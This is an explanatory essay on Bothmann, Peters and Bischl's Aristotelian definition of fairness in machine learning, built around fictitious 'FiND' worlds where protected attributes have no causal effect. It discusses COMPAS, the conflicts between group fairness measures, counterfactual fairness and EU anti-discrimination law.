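# Bothmann, Peters and Bischl on fairness, protected attributes and fictitious worlds

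## Before 2022: automated decisions, fairness measures and causal graphs

Researchers in fair machine learning study how the predictions of statistical models can lead to unjust treatment, and how to prevent it. Most of their work concerns how to measure fairness. In *What is Fairness?* (2025), Ludwig Bothmann, Kristina Peters and Bernd Bischl ask the prior question of what fairness is. They start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. In their account, the task determines what makes two people equal. Where society protects an attribute such as ethnicity, they compare people as they would be in an imagined world where that attribute has no causal effect on the outcome.

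Bothmann is a statistician who leads the Causal and Fair Machine Learning group at LMU Munich, according to his LMU profile. Bischl holds the chair of Statistical Learning and Data Science, where Bothmann works, and co-directs the Munich Center for Machine Learning, according to his own LMU profile. Peters is a criminal lawyer with a master's degree in philosophy who left LMU in 2025 for a chair at Münster, according to his University of Münster CV. The three posted a first version of their paper, *What Is Fairness?*, as a preprint in May 2022 and published the final version at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness three years later. Much of the literature they were responding to grew out of a dispute over one American product.

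### The COMPAS dispute

In automated decision-making, a model's prediction about a person is used to decide how to treat that person. The usual example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, made the tool, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The software turns the answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, into risk scores from 1 to 10.

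ProPublica's May 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* showed how such a score can affect a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After an appeal, the judge cut this to 18 months and said that this would probably have been the original sentence without COMPAS.

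A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, that law or social norms say must not count against a person. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 3 of the German constitution each list several. The 137 COMPAS questions do not include race, but they cover whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that accuracy falls if one drops items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness", the approach of leaving out the protected attribute, because a model can often reconstruct it from other features.

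ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting every medium or high score as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a higher-risk label, against 23.5% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants, as 47.7% of white reoffenders had a low-risk label, against 28.0% of Black reoffenders. Northpointe replied, also accurately, that roughly six in ten people with a higher-risk label reoffended in either group, so the label meant much the same thing whoever received it.

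### Four group measures and why they conflict

The two sides were using different measures of group fairness, that is, different rates to compare between groups. Four such measures matter here.

Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, holds when the groups have the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the model wrongly flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom it misses). Predictive parity holds when the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. Calibration holds when people with the same score, such as 7, reoffend at the same rate in every group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because one group's scores above the cut-off may be higher than the other's.

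ProPublica's counts give these values for COMPAS:

| Measure | Rate to compare | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share with a higher-risk label | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Equalized odds | False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive parity | Share of higher-risk labels that proved correct | 63.0% | 59.1% |

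Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found that the score was approximately calibrated. COMPAS therefore performs tolerably on predictive parity and calibration but badly on the other two measures.

Few people in this dispute defended demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring or university admissions but finds it hard to motivate for predicting crime. That leaves equalized odds against predictive parity and calibration, and here Chouldechova proved that no amount of engineering will deliver everything. For any group,

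FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate (the share of the group that reoffends), PPV the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FNR the false negative rate.

A group's false positive rate follows arithmetically from its base rate, PPV and FNR. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the model flags 400 of the 500 people who reoffend. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 20% and the same PPV and FNR, the model flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 5%. If the base rates differ and the PPVs match, the groups cannot have the same false positive rate and the same FNR unless the model makes no false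 positives.

In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose COMPAS had had the same PPV (0.61) and false negative rate (37.4%) in both groups, matching the values ProPublica found for all defendants together. The identity then gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore have remained in a tool that Northpointe could call even-handed. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at a higher one.

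In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) reached a similar result for scores that serve as probabilities. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group (of the people with score 0.7, 70% reoffend), the same average score y for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score x for non-reoffenders in both groups. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, or (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, then either p is also the same, or x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. They also proved that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

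Later work has mostly extended these results. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ, and a model that hides group membership both overall and within each outcome class loses all its predictive signal. The only real way to avoid the conflict is to let the base rates change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats lawful behaviour as a choice that responds to the consequences of being classified. Equal error rates and predictive parity then become compatible, but if complying with the law is systematically more burdensome for one group, the rewards or penalties attached to classification have to differ by group, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

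So somebody has to choose between the measures, and the theorems are no basis for deciding which. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to handle the conflict. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Similar people and the missing measure of similarity

An older proposal, made by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, in print 2012), compares individuals and holds that a fair classifier treats similar people similarly. They had seen that a company could easily game demographic parity, for instance by deliberately choosing unsuitable members of a protected group as customers to make the group look bad.

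In their formal version, the classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, Mx. A function d gives the distance between any two people for the task, from 0 (alike) to 1 (entirely unlike), and D gives the distance between two distributions. Fairness requires D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. A classifier that gives everyone the same chances always passes, so the company uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the classifier that best serves its interests within the constraint.

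Everything then depends on the metric d, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to such a metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, d expresses the truth about who is similar to whom. Failing that, it expresses society's best approximation, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. They expect machine learning to help with comparisons within a group, but think that comparisons between groups, on which any charge of discrimination depends, may need human insight. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that even writing down a suitable metric could be infeasible for a very large population.

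Two defendants may each have three prior arrests, and one of them may live where the police make far more stops. Whether they are similar depends on how they got their records, which a table of features and outcomes does not include.

### Causal graphs

The group measures have the same limitation, as Hardt and colleagues proved for their own. They call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and protected attribute, as all four measures above do. Two processes can produce identical statistics even though people would judge one fair and the other unfair, and no oblivious measure can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires assumptions about what causes what.

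A causal graph represents such assumptions as a diagram of variables and arrows, without loops, in which each arrow is a direct causal effect. Bothmann and colleagues draw one for COMPAS. Ethnicity is the protected attribute, age and gender are background variables, and reoffending within two years is the outcome. The graph also includes the number of prior offences and the charge degree (how serious the current charge is). Ethnicity, age and gender each have arrows to prior offences and to charge degree, and all five variables have arrows to reoffending.

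Ethnicity thus affects reoffending both directly and indirectly. The direct effect is the arrow from ethnicity to reoffending, which passes through no other variable in the graph. The indirect effects pass through prior offences and charge degree. Deleting the ethnicity column from the data leaves the indirect effects in place, which is the causal explanation of why unawareness fails.

An effect is "direct" only relative to the variables in the graph. Bothmann and colleagues mention that ethnicity has consequences for education and place of residence, and that police and courts may detect and convict members of some groups more often. They do not suppose that ethnicity itself makes anyone commit crimes. The possibility of unequal detection matters a good deal for COMPAS, because ProPublica measured "reoffending" by re-arrest. If biased policing raises one group's recorded base rate, the p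 in Chouldechova's identity already includes part of the injustice under dispute.

Age and gender are confounders in this graph because each is a common cause of two other variables, and so produces an association between them beyond any effect that one has on the other. Older defendants have had more years to accumulate prior offences, and age also affects the chance of reoffending. Anyone who compares defendants with many priors to defendants with few, and ignores age, will misjudge what the priors themselves contribute. An analyst has to account for this confounding before tracing the effect of ethnicity through prior offences. The graph's accuracy also depends on the knowledge used to draw it. Bothmann and colleagues offer theirs as an illustration, and say that a true graph would be more complex and would need experts on the subject.

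Other researchers had been defining fairness on such graphs since about 2017. Bothmann and colleagues grant that this work, like the work on group measures, often solves important specific problems. But they complain that the field asks how to measure the fairness of models and how to make models fair, and mostly skips the question of what fairness is. They say that laws and policy statements do not define it either, and that most attempts in the literature end in vague definitions. The criticism is justified for the group measures, which people adopted and defended for years without agreeing on what they were supposed to measure. It is less justified for Dwork and colleagues, who began from a principle close to Aristotle's, although they took the measure of similarity as given and built their mathematics on it.

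## 2022: fairness as treating equals equally

Bothmann and colleagues introduce their idea of fairness with the example of dividing a cake among guests. If no difference between the guests matters, everyone should get an equal slice. If hunger matters, equal slices are unfair to the hungriest, and the host has to decide how much more cake the hungrier guests should get. The division can be unfair even if it doesn't involve anyone's gender or ethnicity.

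### Aristotle's proportions

Bothmann and colleagues take both ways of dividing from Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. For Aristotle, a just distribution involves at least two people and two shares, and the ratio between the shares must match the ratio between the people's claims. A guest with twice the claim of another should get twice as much cake. He notes that mathematicians call this proportion geometrical.

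Aristotle discusses arithmetic proportion in his next chapter, on correcting wrongs. When one person defrauds another, the judge takes away the gain and compensates the loss, regardless of which of them is the better person. Bothmann and Peters (2024), in *Fairness als Qualitätskriterium im Maschinellen Lernen*, give the example of a sale in which the price depends on the goods, not the buyer.

If t(i) is the treatment of person i and k is a constant, the two proportions become:

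- arithmetic: t(i) = k for everyone
- geometric: t(i) = k·m(i)

The first formula is a loose reading of Aristotle, whose judge restores an earlier balance rather than giving everyone the same amount. The formula does keep the judge's disregard for who the parties are.

In the second formula, m(i) is the person's task-specific merit, which determines whether two people are equal for a given decision. Earlier versions of the paper call it "worthiness". For a loan, it might be the probability of repaying. Merit can also be an undesirable trait, as with COMPAS, where it is the probability of reoffending and a higher value leads to harsher treatment.

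Strict proportionality is too narrow for most decisions, so the general version counts a treatment as fair if and only if t(i) = s(m(i)), where the treatment function s turns a person's merit m(i) into their treatment t(i). This function must be monotonic, so as merit rises the treatment can only move in one direction or stay the same. Requiring s to be strictly monotonic would ensure that unequals always receive unequal treatment. Bothmann and Peters don't require this, because people accept some plateaus as fair, such as a tax rate that rises with income up to a limit and then stays flat.

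The formula leaves open three normative questions that cannot be settled with data: what counts as merit for the task, which attributes deserve protection, and what shape the treatment function should have. Aristotle had already observed that although everyone agrees awards should follow merit, democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence.

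### From a prediction to an unfair treatment

Bothmann and colleagues hold that a model cannot itself be fair or unfair, because fairness in the ordinary sense concerns how people treat people, and a model only estimates merit. A court could use the same risk score to lengthen a sentence or to offer a place on a support programme, and each use would need a separate argument for its fairness. Nobody can therefore certify a model as fair without knowing the treatment function that will use its estimates.

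A poor model can still cause unfair treatment. Bothmann and colleagues call one kind descriptively unfair. Suppose two people differ only in a feature that has no causal effect on the outcome, so their true probabilities are the same. If the model estimates different probabilities for them, and they are treated differently as a result, the treatment is descriptively unfair with respect to that feature. This applies to any such feature, whether ethnicity or shoe size. Accordingly, the 2022 abstract discusses fairness problems before it mentions protected attributes. If the feature does affect the outcome, the two people are unequal and treating them differently is not descriptively unfair, though it may be unfair on the normative grounds that protected attributes introduce.

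The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. First, the model uses a short list of variables, while a person's true probability, as Bothmann and Peters define it, depends on all of that person's characteristics and history, which may be infinitely many facts. Second, the model has to learn from limited data how those variables relate to the outcome. More data of the same kind reduces this estimation error but not the error from missing information.

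Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, but one has a true repayment probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The model gives both a score of 0.7. If applicants with this record divide evenly between the two types, 70% of them repay, so the score is calibrated and its estimation error is zero. It still differs from each applicant's true probability by 0.2.

Whether that makes their treatment unfair depends on the treatment function. The table compares a bank that lends in proportion to merit, offering €10,000 times the repayment probability, with a bank that accepts everyone whose probability is above 0.6.

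| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Estimated probability | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fair proportional loan | €9,000 | €5,000 |
| Actual proportional loan | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| Fair decision at the cut-off | Accept | Reject |
| Actual decision at the cut-off | Accept | Accept |

The proportional bank treats both applicants unfairly, disadvantaging one and favouring the other. The bank with the cut-off misjudges only the second. If it lowered the cut-off to 0.4, it would misjudge neither, even though its model would still make the same errors.

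This limits the most striking claim in the Munich work, that almost everyone subject to a model-based decision is treated unfairly. Bothmann and colleagues attach the condition that the treatment function is injective, meaning that different merits always lead to different treatments. Every error in estimating merit then changes the treatment, so the claim follows. It applies to interest rates that vary smoothly with risk, but not to yes-or-no decisions on bail, admission or credit, where an error matters only if it moves someone across the threshold.

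A cut-off of 0.6 treats applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.61 and 0.99 alike, but treats applicants at 0.59 and 0.61 as differently as possible. Dwork and colleagues require that similar people be treated similarly, which would forbid the second result if similarity is measured by repayment probability. The Munich definition permits both results, and whoever chooses s has to justify them.

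Bothmann and Peters accept that, strictly speaking, basically every treatment based on a model is unfair. They propose defining a tolerance, a gap between true and estimated probability that society regards as harmless. In the loan example, both estimates would be unfair under a tolerance of 0.1 but acceptable under one of 0.25. Somebody also has to choose the tolerance, which in effect adds a fourth normative question to the three.

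### Calibration for each person, and accuracy

A model is individually well-calibrated if its prediction for each person equals that person's true probability. This is much stricter than calibration within groups, as the two applicants show. It is also impossible to verify person by person, because an applicant takes out the loan once and either repays or defaults, and either result is compatible with a probability of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. Only a long series of identical applicants in identical circumstances could distinguish these probabilities.

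Bothmann and colleagues fall back on checking calibration in all computationally identifiable subgroups, that is, all the groups that a feasible computation can pick out from the recorded data. An auditor would compare predicted with actual repayment among women, among people under 30, and in every combination of such groups. This demanding test would expose many estimation errors that an average over a large group hides. But it cannot separate the two loan applicants, because their records are identical and they always fall into the same subgroup, so the model passes. The fallback therefore does almost nothing about the coarseness of the information, which an auditor can reduce only by collecting new variables.

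If merit determines the right treatment, a decision-maker who misjudges merit will tend to get the treatment wrong. Bothmann and colleagues therefore describe predictive performance as necessary for fairness and deny that the two are irreconcilable. Suppose the bank learns that the first applicant has a permanent job and that the second's contract ends next month, and a better model now gives them 0.9 and 0.5. The predictions are more accurate, and the loans are fairer for the same reason. Bothmann and Peters don't dispute that accuracy often falls when developers impose demographic parity or a similar measure. They find this unsurprising, since any such constraint restricts the model. On their account, though, accuracy is being traded against a particular group measure, not fairness itself.

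Property tax is a real case close to t = k·m, with a home's market value as merit. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) measures the accuracy of American assessments against sale prices, and their fairness by how regressive they are, meaning how much they overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Across counties and years from 2018 to 2023, more accurate assessments were also fairer. This fits the Munich view, but it partly follows from how accuracy and fairness are measured, because regressivity is a pattern in the errors and assessments without errors can't be regressive.

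Accuracy is not sufficient for fairness. Where policing is unequal, a model could predict re-arrest perfectly and still estimate reoffending wrongly. Perfect accuracy is also unnecessary when treatment depends on a cut-off, because the estimate only has to fall on the correct side. The defensible claim is that fairness requires estimates of the chosen merit that are accurate enough for the chosen treatment function.

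### Is the principle empty?

That version depends heavily on the word "chosen", and a well-known objection in legal theory starts there. In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that "treat likes alike" has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. Applying it requires outside values that settle which people and which treatments are alike, and once we have those values, the principle adds nothing. Westen also thought that talk of equality causes confusion and logical errors, and wanted lawyers to abandon it.

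The Munich formula is open to this criticism. Once the bank has fixed m and s, the formula determines each applicant's treatment separately, so comparing applicants adds nothing. If the bank may define merit however it likes, it can choose a definition that fits the treatment it already planned, and any treatment will then count as fair.

One reply is that Westen shows only that equality is insufficient by itself, which few people would deny. A more ambitious reply is to find a version of the principle that isn't a tautology. The American law professor Peters (1997), who is not the Munich co-author, agrees with Westen that the traditional statement amounts to saying that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But he also identifies a substantive principle, that the fact that one person has received a certain treatment is itself a reason to give it to another person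 in the same position. This principle would make comparison matter, but it would also give a bank that had mistakenly lent to one hopeless applicant a reason to lend to the next hopeless applicant. Bothmann and colleagues include no such principle in their definition, under which the second applicant's treatment depends only on that applicant's own merit.

The first reply suits Bothmann, Peters and Bischl better. They never claim to derive merit from Aristotle, and they list, as normative questions, the outside values they need. Their formula helps organise a dispute. To apply it, a bank or court must state what it counts as merit and how merit affects treatment, and critics can then challenge either answer or show that the institution departed from it. Westen's objection does rule out the stronger reading that the Aristotelian principle could by itself show COMPAS to be fair or unfair.

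### Does a person have one true probability?

A second doubt is whether each applicant has a single repayment probability for the model to estimate. An applicant may be a nurse, a tenant, a 30-year-old and a resident of Leipzig, and the repayment rate may differ between these groups and their combinations. The statistics don't determine which of these rates is the applicant's own probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid compares many interpretations of probability and concludes that individual risk remains an elusive concept.

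Bothmann and Peters in effect choose the narrowest possible reference class, since they condition on everything about the person. But that class has only one member, who repays or doesn't, so there is no frequency from which to derive a probability. If the world is deterministic, full information would make every true probability 0 or 1. The applicants' 0.9 and 0.5 would then result from using an intermediate level of detail, and would be no more "true" than the 0.7.

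The account can still hold if merit is relative to an agreed list of facts. Merit would then be the repayment rate among people who share those facts, and the subgroup checks would test it without using individual probabilities. But the charge of near-universal unfairness would be much weaker. If the list contains only what is in the two applicants' records, both have a merit of 0.7 and the bank has treated both fairly. Anyone who thinks the first applicant has a complaint must argue that the bank should have asked for more information, which is a dispute about what merit is, not about the model's accuracy.

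### German rent indexes

The German legislature has already drawn up such a list for rent law. Many cities publish a rent index, which estimates the usual local rent for a given flat. The civil code bases that figure on the flat's type, size, location, fittings and condition, including its energy efficiency. Other features, such as how long the tenant has lived there, also affect rents. Lawyers call these "extra-legal". A regulation in force since July 2022 lets statisticians use them when choosing a regression model. But its official explanation bars statisticians from considering them "directly", a term it does not define, when determining the rent for a particular flat.

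Kauermann and Windmann (2023), in *Die Berücksichtigung von außergesetzlichen Merkmalen bei der Mietspiegelerstellung*, examined what statisticians could do within this rule. One option is to omit the extra-legal features altogether. Another is to train the model with them and then, when predicting, to treat their values as missing and fill in a substitute, either the average or a value predicted from the flat's legal features. Bothmann and Peters reproduce the results for Munich, where R² is the share of the variation in rents that the model explains:

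| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Use all features (unlawful, for comparison) | 0.53 |
| Omit the extra-legal features | 0.39 |
| Fill in averages | 0.20 |
| Fill in predicted values | 0.47 |

Kauermann and Windmann recommend filling in predicted values. Bothmann and Peters treat the extra-legal features as protected attributes and ask whether this method keeps them out of the prediction. They conclude that it complies with the law, because the tenant's actual length of tenancy is never used. But the information still enters indirectly. They compare this to a bank that may not use gender and so predicts it from other data. If the bank knows that an applicant has been pregnant, the prediction is certain, and the bank can discriminate exactly as if it had used gender. They argue that if predicted values do better than averages, one must assume that the legal features are serving as proxies for the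 extra-legal ones.

Omitting the features has the same defect, since it is fairness through unawareness. In the Munich data, a model without length of tenancy greatly overestimates the effect of a new floor, because new floors and length of tenancy are strongly correlated.

Filling in predicted values and omitting the extra-legal features look even more alike than Bothmann and Peters suggest. They show that, in a linear model, filling in predicted values only changes the coefficients of the legal features. With ordinary least squares on the same data and features, the standard formula for omitted-variable bias shows that the new coefficients are identical to those of the model that omits the extra-legal features. The gap between 0.39 and 0.47 must therefore come from outside this set-up, perhaps from non-linear predictions of categorical features. This strengthens their point about proxies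 but weakens the case for treating predicted values as a distinct remedy.

Bothmann and Peters leave it to the legislature to decide whether indirect use is acceptable. If it is not, they propose the much more laborious method of building a causal model of how the features affect rents and using it to translate the data into a world where the extra-legal features have no influence on the rent.

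## 2022 to 2025: protected attributes and the fictitious world

The imagined rental market, in which length of tenancy has no influence on rent, is one example of a fictitious world. Bothmann and colleagues use such worlds wherever law or social norms protect an attribute, because their definition of merit alone would allow unequal treatment based on that attribute. If ethnicity affects loan repayment, two applicants who differ only in ethnicity have unequal merit, so the definition would let a bank treat them differently.

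Bothmann, Peters and Bischl propose measuring merit in an imagined world that they call fictitious and normatively desired, or FiND for short. There, the protected attribute does not influence the outcome, either directly or through other variables. A person's merit is their probability of the outcome in that world, and two people are normatively equal if they have the same merit there. A treatment is normatively unfair if the attribute's real-world effects make it differ from the treatment that the person's merit in the FiND world would call for.

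An invented example shows the difference. Suppose every member of group B gets two fewer years of schooling because of discrimination, and the probability of repaying a loan is 0.05 times the number of years of schooling. Anna and Alex belong to group A, and Ben to group B.

| Applicant | Years of schooling | Repayment probability | Years in the FiND world | Probability in the FiND world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
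| Anna (A) | 12 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Alex (A) | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Ben (B) | 10 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 |

Ben is equal to Alex in the real world but to Anna in the FiND world. A bank that applies a cut-off of 0.55 to real-world probabilities accepts Anna and rejects the two men. This treats Ben unfairly, even though the bank's model predicts perfectly. On this account, the model still has to be accurate, but about the FiND world.

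If the bank lends to 100 people like Ben, it should expect 50 defaults, not the 40 that their merit in the FiND world implies. The definition specifies how the bank should treat Ben, but not who should pay for the extra defaults. Defaulting can also hurt the borrower.

### Deleting arrows from the COMPAS graph

In the FiND world, the COMPAS graph lacks the three arrows from ethnicity to prior offences, charge degree and reoffending. The rest of the graph stays the same, including the arrows from age and gender. Defendants keep their ethnicity, but the facts that it helped to produce are different. A Black defendant with four recorded offences, some of them the result of heavier policing, might have two in the FiND world.

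Treating age and gender as background variables is a normative choice. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on age or sex. Protecting them as well would require deleting six more arrows, and none of the remaining differences between defendants would then be caused by any of the three attributes.

### More than one fictitious world

Deleting the arrows does not determine the values that people have afterwards. In the example, Ben gained two years of schooling because group A was the reference group. If group B were the reference, Ben would keep his 10 years, while Anna would drop to 10 and Alex to 8. Either way, schooling would be independent of group membership, and Ben and Anna would have the same number of years.

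By 2024 the Munich group had conceded that there are several FiND worlds. In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) use men as the reference group for most of their work on credit data, but consider women, or something in between, equally valid in terms of fairness. Using women as the reference instead mainly shifted everyone's predictions.

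Such a shift doesn't change who is equal to whom, but it can change how people are treated if the treatment depends on a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.55, Anna and Ben both get loans when group A is the reference, and nobody gets one when group B is. With COMPAS, taking white defendants as the reference would tend to lower Black defendants' risk scores. Taking Black defendants as the reference would tend to raise white defendants' scores, so a court that kept its cut-off would detain more people and benefit no defendant. Both worlds remove the effect of ethnicity, but few people would find them equally desirable. Whoever applies the method therefore has to choose the reference group and the treatment function together, on normative grounds.

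### Neutrality, focus and substantive equality

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl distinguish between neutrality, which removes a protected attribute's influence from the decision, and focus, which uses the attribute deliberately, as in affirmative action. Their FiND world is a tool for neutrality, and they leave focus to later work. In the example, neutrality puts Ben level with Anna, whereas focus might put him ahead of her so that more members of group B get loans.

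Neutrality in this sense differs from blindness, because the bank has to know that Ben belongs to group B before it can credit him with the two missing years. This adjustment could cause legal trouble in the United States, where anti-discrimination doctrine strongly favors decisions that ignore protected attributes. A judge might well see it as a preference for group B.

In 2021, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues drew a related distinction between formal and substantive equality in EU non-discrimination law. Fairness methods that serve formal equality treat the status quo as neutral and are meant to avoid making it worse. Balancing error rates is an example, because errors are measured against the recorded outcome, even if injustice produced that outcome. Methods that serve substantive equality are meant to correct the status quo. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker place the FiND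 world in the second group. This is right, because crediting Ben with 12 years changes the result that his actual record would give him.

The group came closer to focus in February 2025 with *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025). A privilege score is a person's predicted probability in the real world minus their predicted probability in the FiND world, so Ben's would be 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The group suggests that these scores can identify individuals who qualify for affirmative action. If the action only cancels the difference, it does no more than neutrality already requires. Putting Ben ahead of Anna would need an argument beyond the scores.

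### Counterfactual fairness

The closest rival to the Munich definition is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. On their definition, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Formally, for every outcome y and every other group g′,

P(Ŷ(G←g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

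where G is the protected attribute, X the person's recorded features, and Ŷ(G←g′) the prediction the person would receive if G were set to g′. Both sides concern the same person, with record x and actual group g.

Checking this for Ben takes three steps. An analyst first infers what is true of him apart from his group's effects. In the example, he would have had 12 years of schooling without discrimination. The analyst then changes his group from B to A and recalculates everything it affects, which produces a counterfactual twin with 12 years of schooling. Finally, the analyst compares the model's predictions for Ben and his twin. A model that uses recorded schooling predicts 0.50 for Ben and 0.60 for his twin, so it fails the check.

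Under Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from the attribute to them. In the COMPAS graph, this leaves age and gender. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so *Fairness and Machine Fairness* is too strict in concluding that a prediction is counterfactually unfair if any variable is sensitive to the protected attribute. A bank could use schooling and still make counterfactually fair predictions if it added two years for every member of group B, since Ben and his twin would then both count as having 12 years.

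Both approaches thus use an imagined world, but they differ in what they change. Kusner and colleagues change Ben's group and keep the causal relations, so his twin lives in a world where group B is still deprived of schooling. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl keep Ben in group B and remove the deprivation. They allow his real-world and FiND-world predictions to differ and say the bank should act on the latter, whereas counterfactual fairness requires the predictions for Ben and his twin to match.

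Matching alone is a weak requirement. A model that gives everyone 0.5 is counterfactually fair, because it uses no variables and so satisfies the condition in Lemma 1. But Anna and Alex are unequal in both worlds, and a bank that lends in proportion to this model's predictions gives them the same loan. This violates Aristotle's principle by treating unequals equally.

In practice, nobody would build the constant model. Developers normally impose counterfactual fairness as a constraint and then make the predictions as accurate as they can, which makes the two approaches much more similar. Among people who would have had 12 years of schooling without discrimination, 60% of those in group A repay, compared with 50% of those in group B. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate single prediction for all of them is 0.55. Ben and Anna therefore get the same prediction, as they do under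 the Munich definition, but it lies between the two groups' repayment rates. The advantage of the Munich definition is that it specifies what the prediction should estimate, so it rules out the constant model without a separate accuracy requirement.

The Munich authors also argue that their approach satisfies counterfactual fairness, a claim Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) repeat in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. This holds in the example, where the bank moves Ben from 10 years to 12 and predicts 0.60. His twin in group A already has 12 years, needs no adjustment and also gets 0.60.

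This works only if a person's twin keeps the same rank, so that someone at the 30th percentile of schooling in group B would also have been at the 30th percentile in group A. Suppose instead that Ben and Bea, both in group B, each have 10 years of schooling, but discrimination took four years from Ben and none from Bea. Ben's twin has 14 years and Bea's has 10, so the twins get predictions of 0.70 and 0.50. The bank sees two identical records and has to adjust both to the same number of years. If that number is 12, Ben and Bea both get 0.60, which matches neither twin's prediction. No data could reveal the problem, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker accept that individual causal effects can never be identified, and claim only "quasi-individual" fairness for their method.

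### Path-specific fairness and the law

Under both counterfactual fairness and the original FiND world, every effect of the protected attribute is unfair. But path-specific fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines it, allows a protected attribute to influence decisions along certain causal paths and not others. A blog post, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), gives the example of a Black high-school student with a grade average of 3.7 who does not get a callback. Whether this was fair depends on how his white counterpart would have fared. If both knowledge and race affect grades, and only the influence of knowledge is fair, the comparison has to adjust for the influence of race.

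The choice of paths matters greatly for COMPAS. In a teaching example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Bareinboim and Plecko imagine a judge who allows the number of prior offences and the charge degree to count, but not the number of juvenile offences. The Munich graph has no variable for juvenile offences. This judge would therefore delete only one of its three arrows from ethnicity, the direct one to reoffending, so a Black defendant with four prior offences would still have four.

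The Munich authors objected that path-specific fairness does not reflect many current laws. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker explain that many laws forbid discrimination based on a protected attribute, regardless of which path the effect follows. They cite the EU Charter, whose Article 21 contains no exception for particular paths.

But the more detailed law on these cases makes exceptions. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone treats a person less favourably because of ethnicity, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. An employer or landlord can justify an indirectly discriminatory rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Even the Charter allows proportionate limits on the rights it lists.

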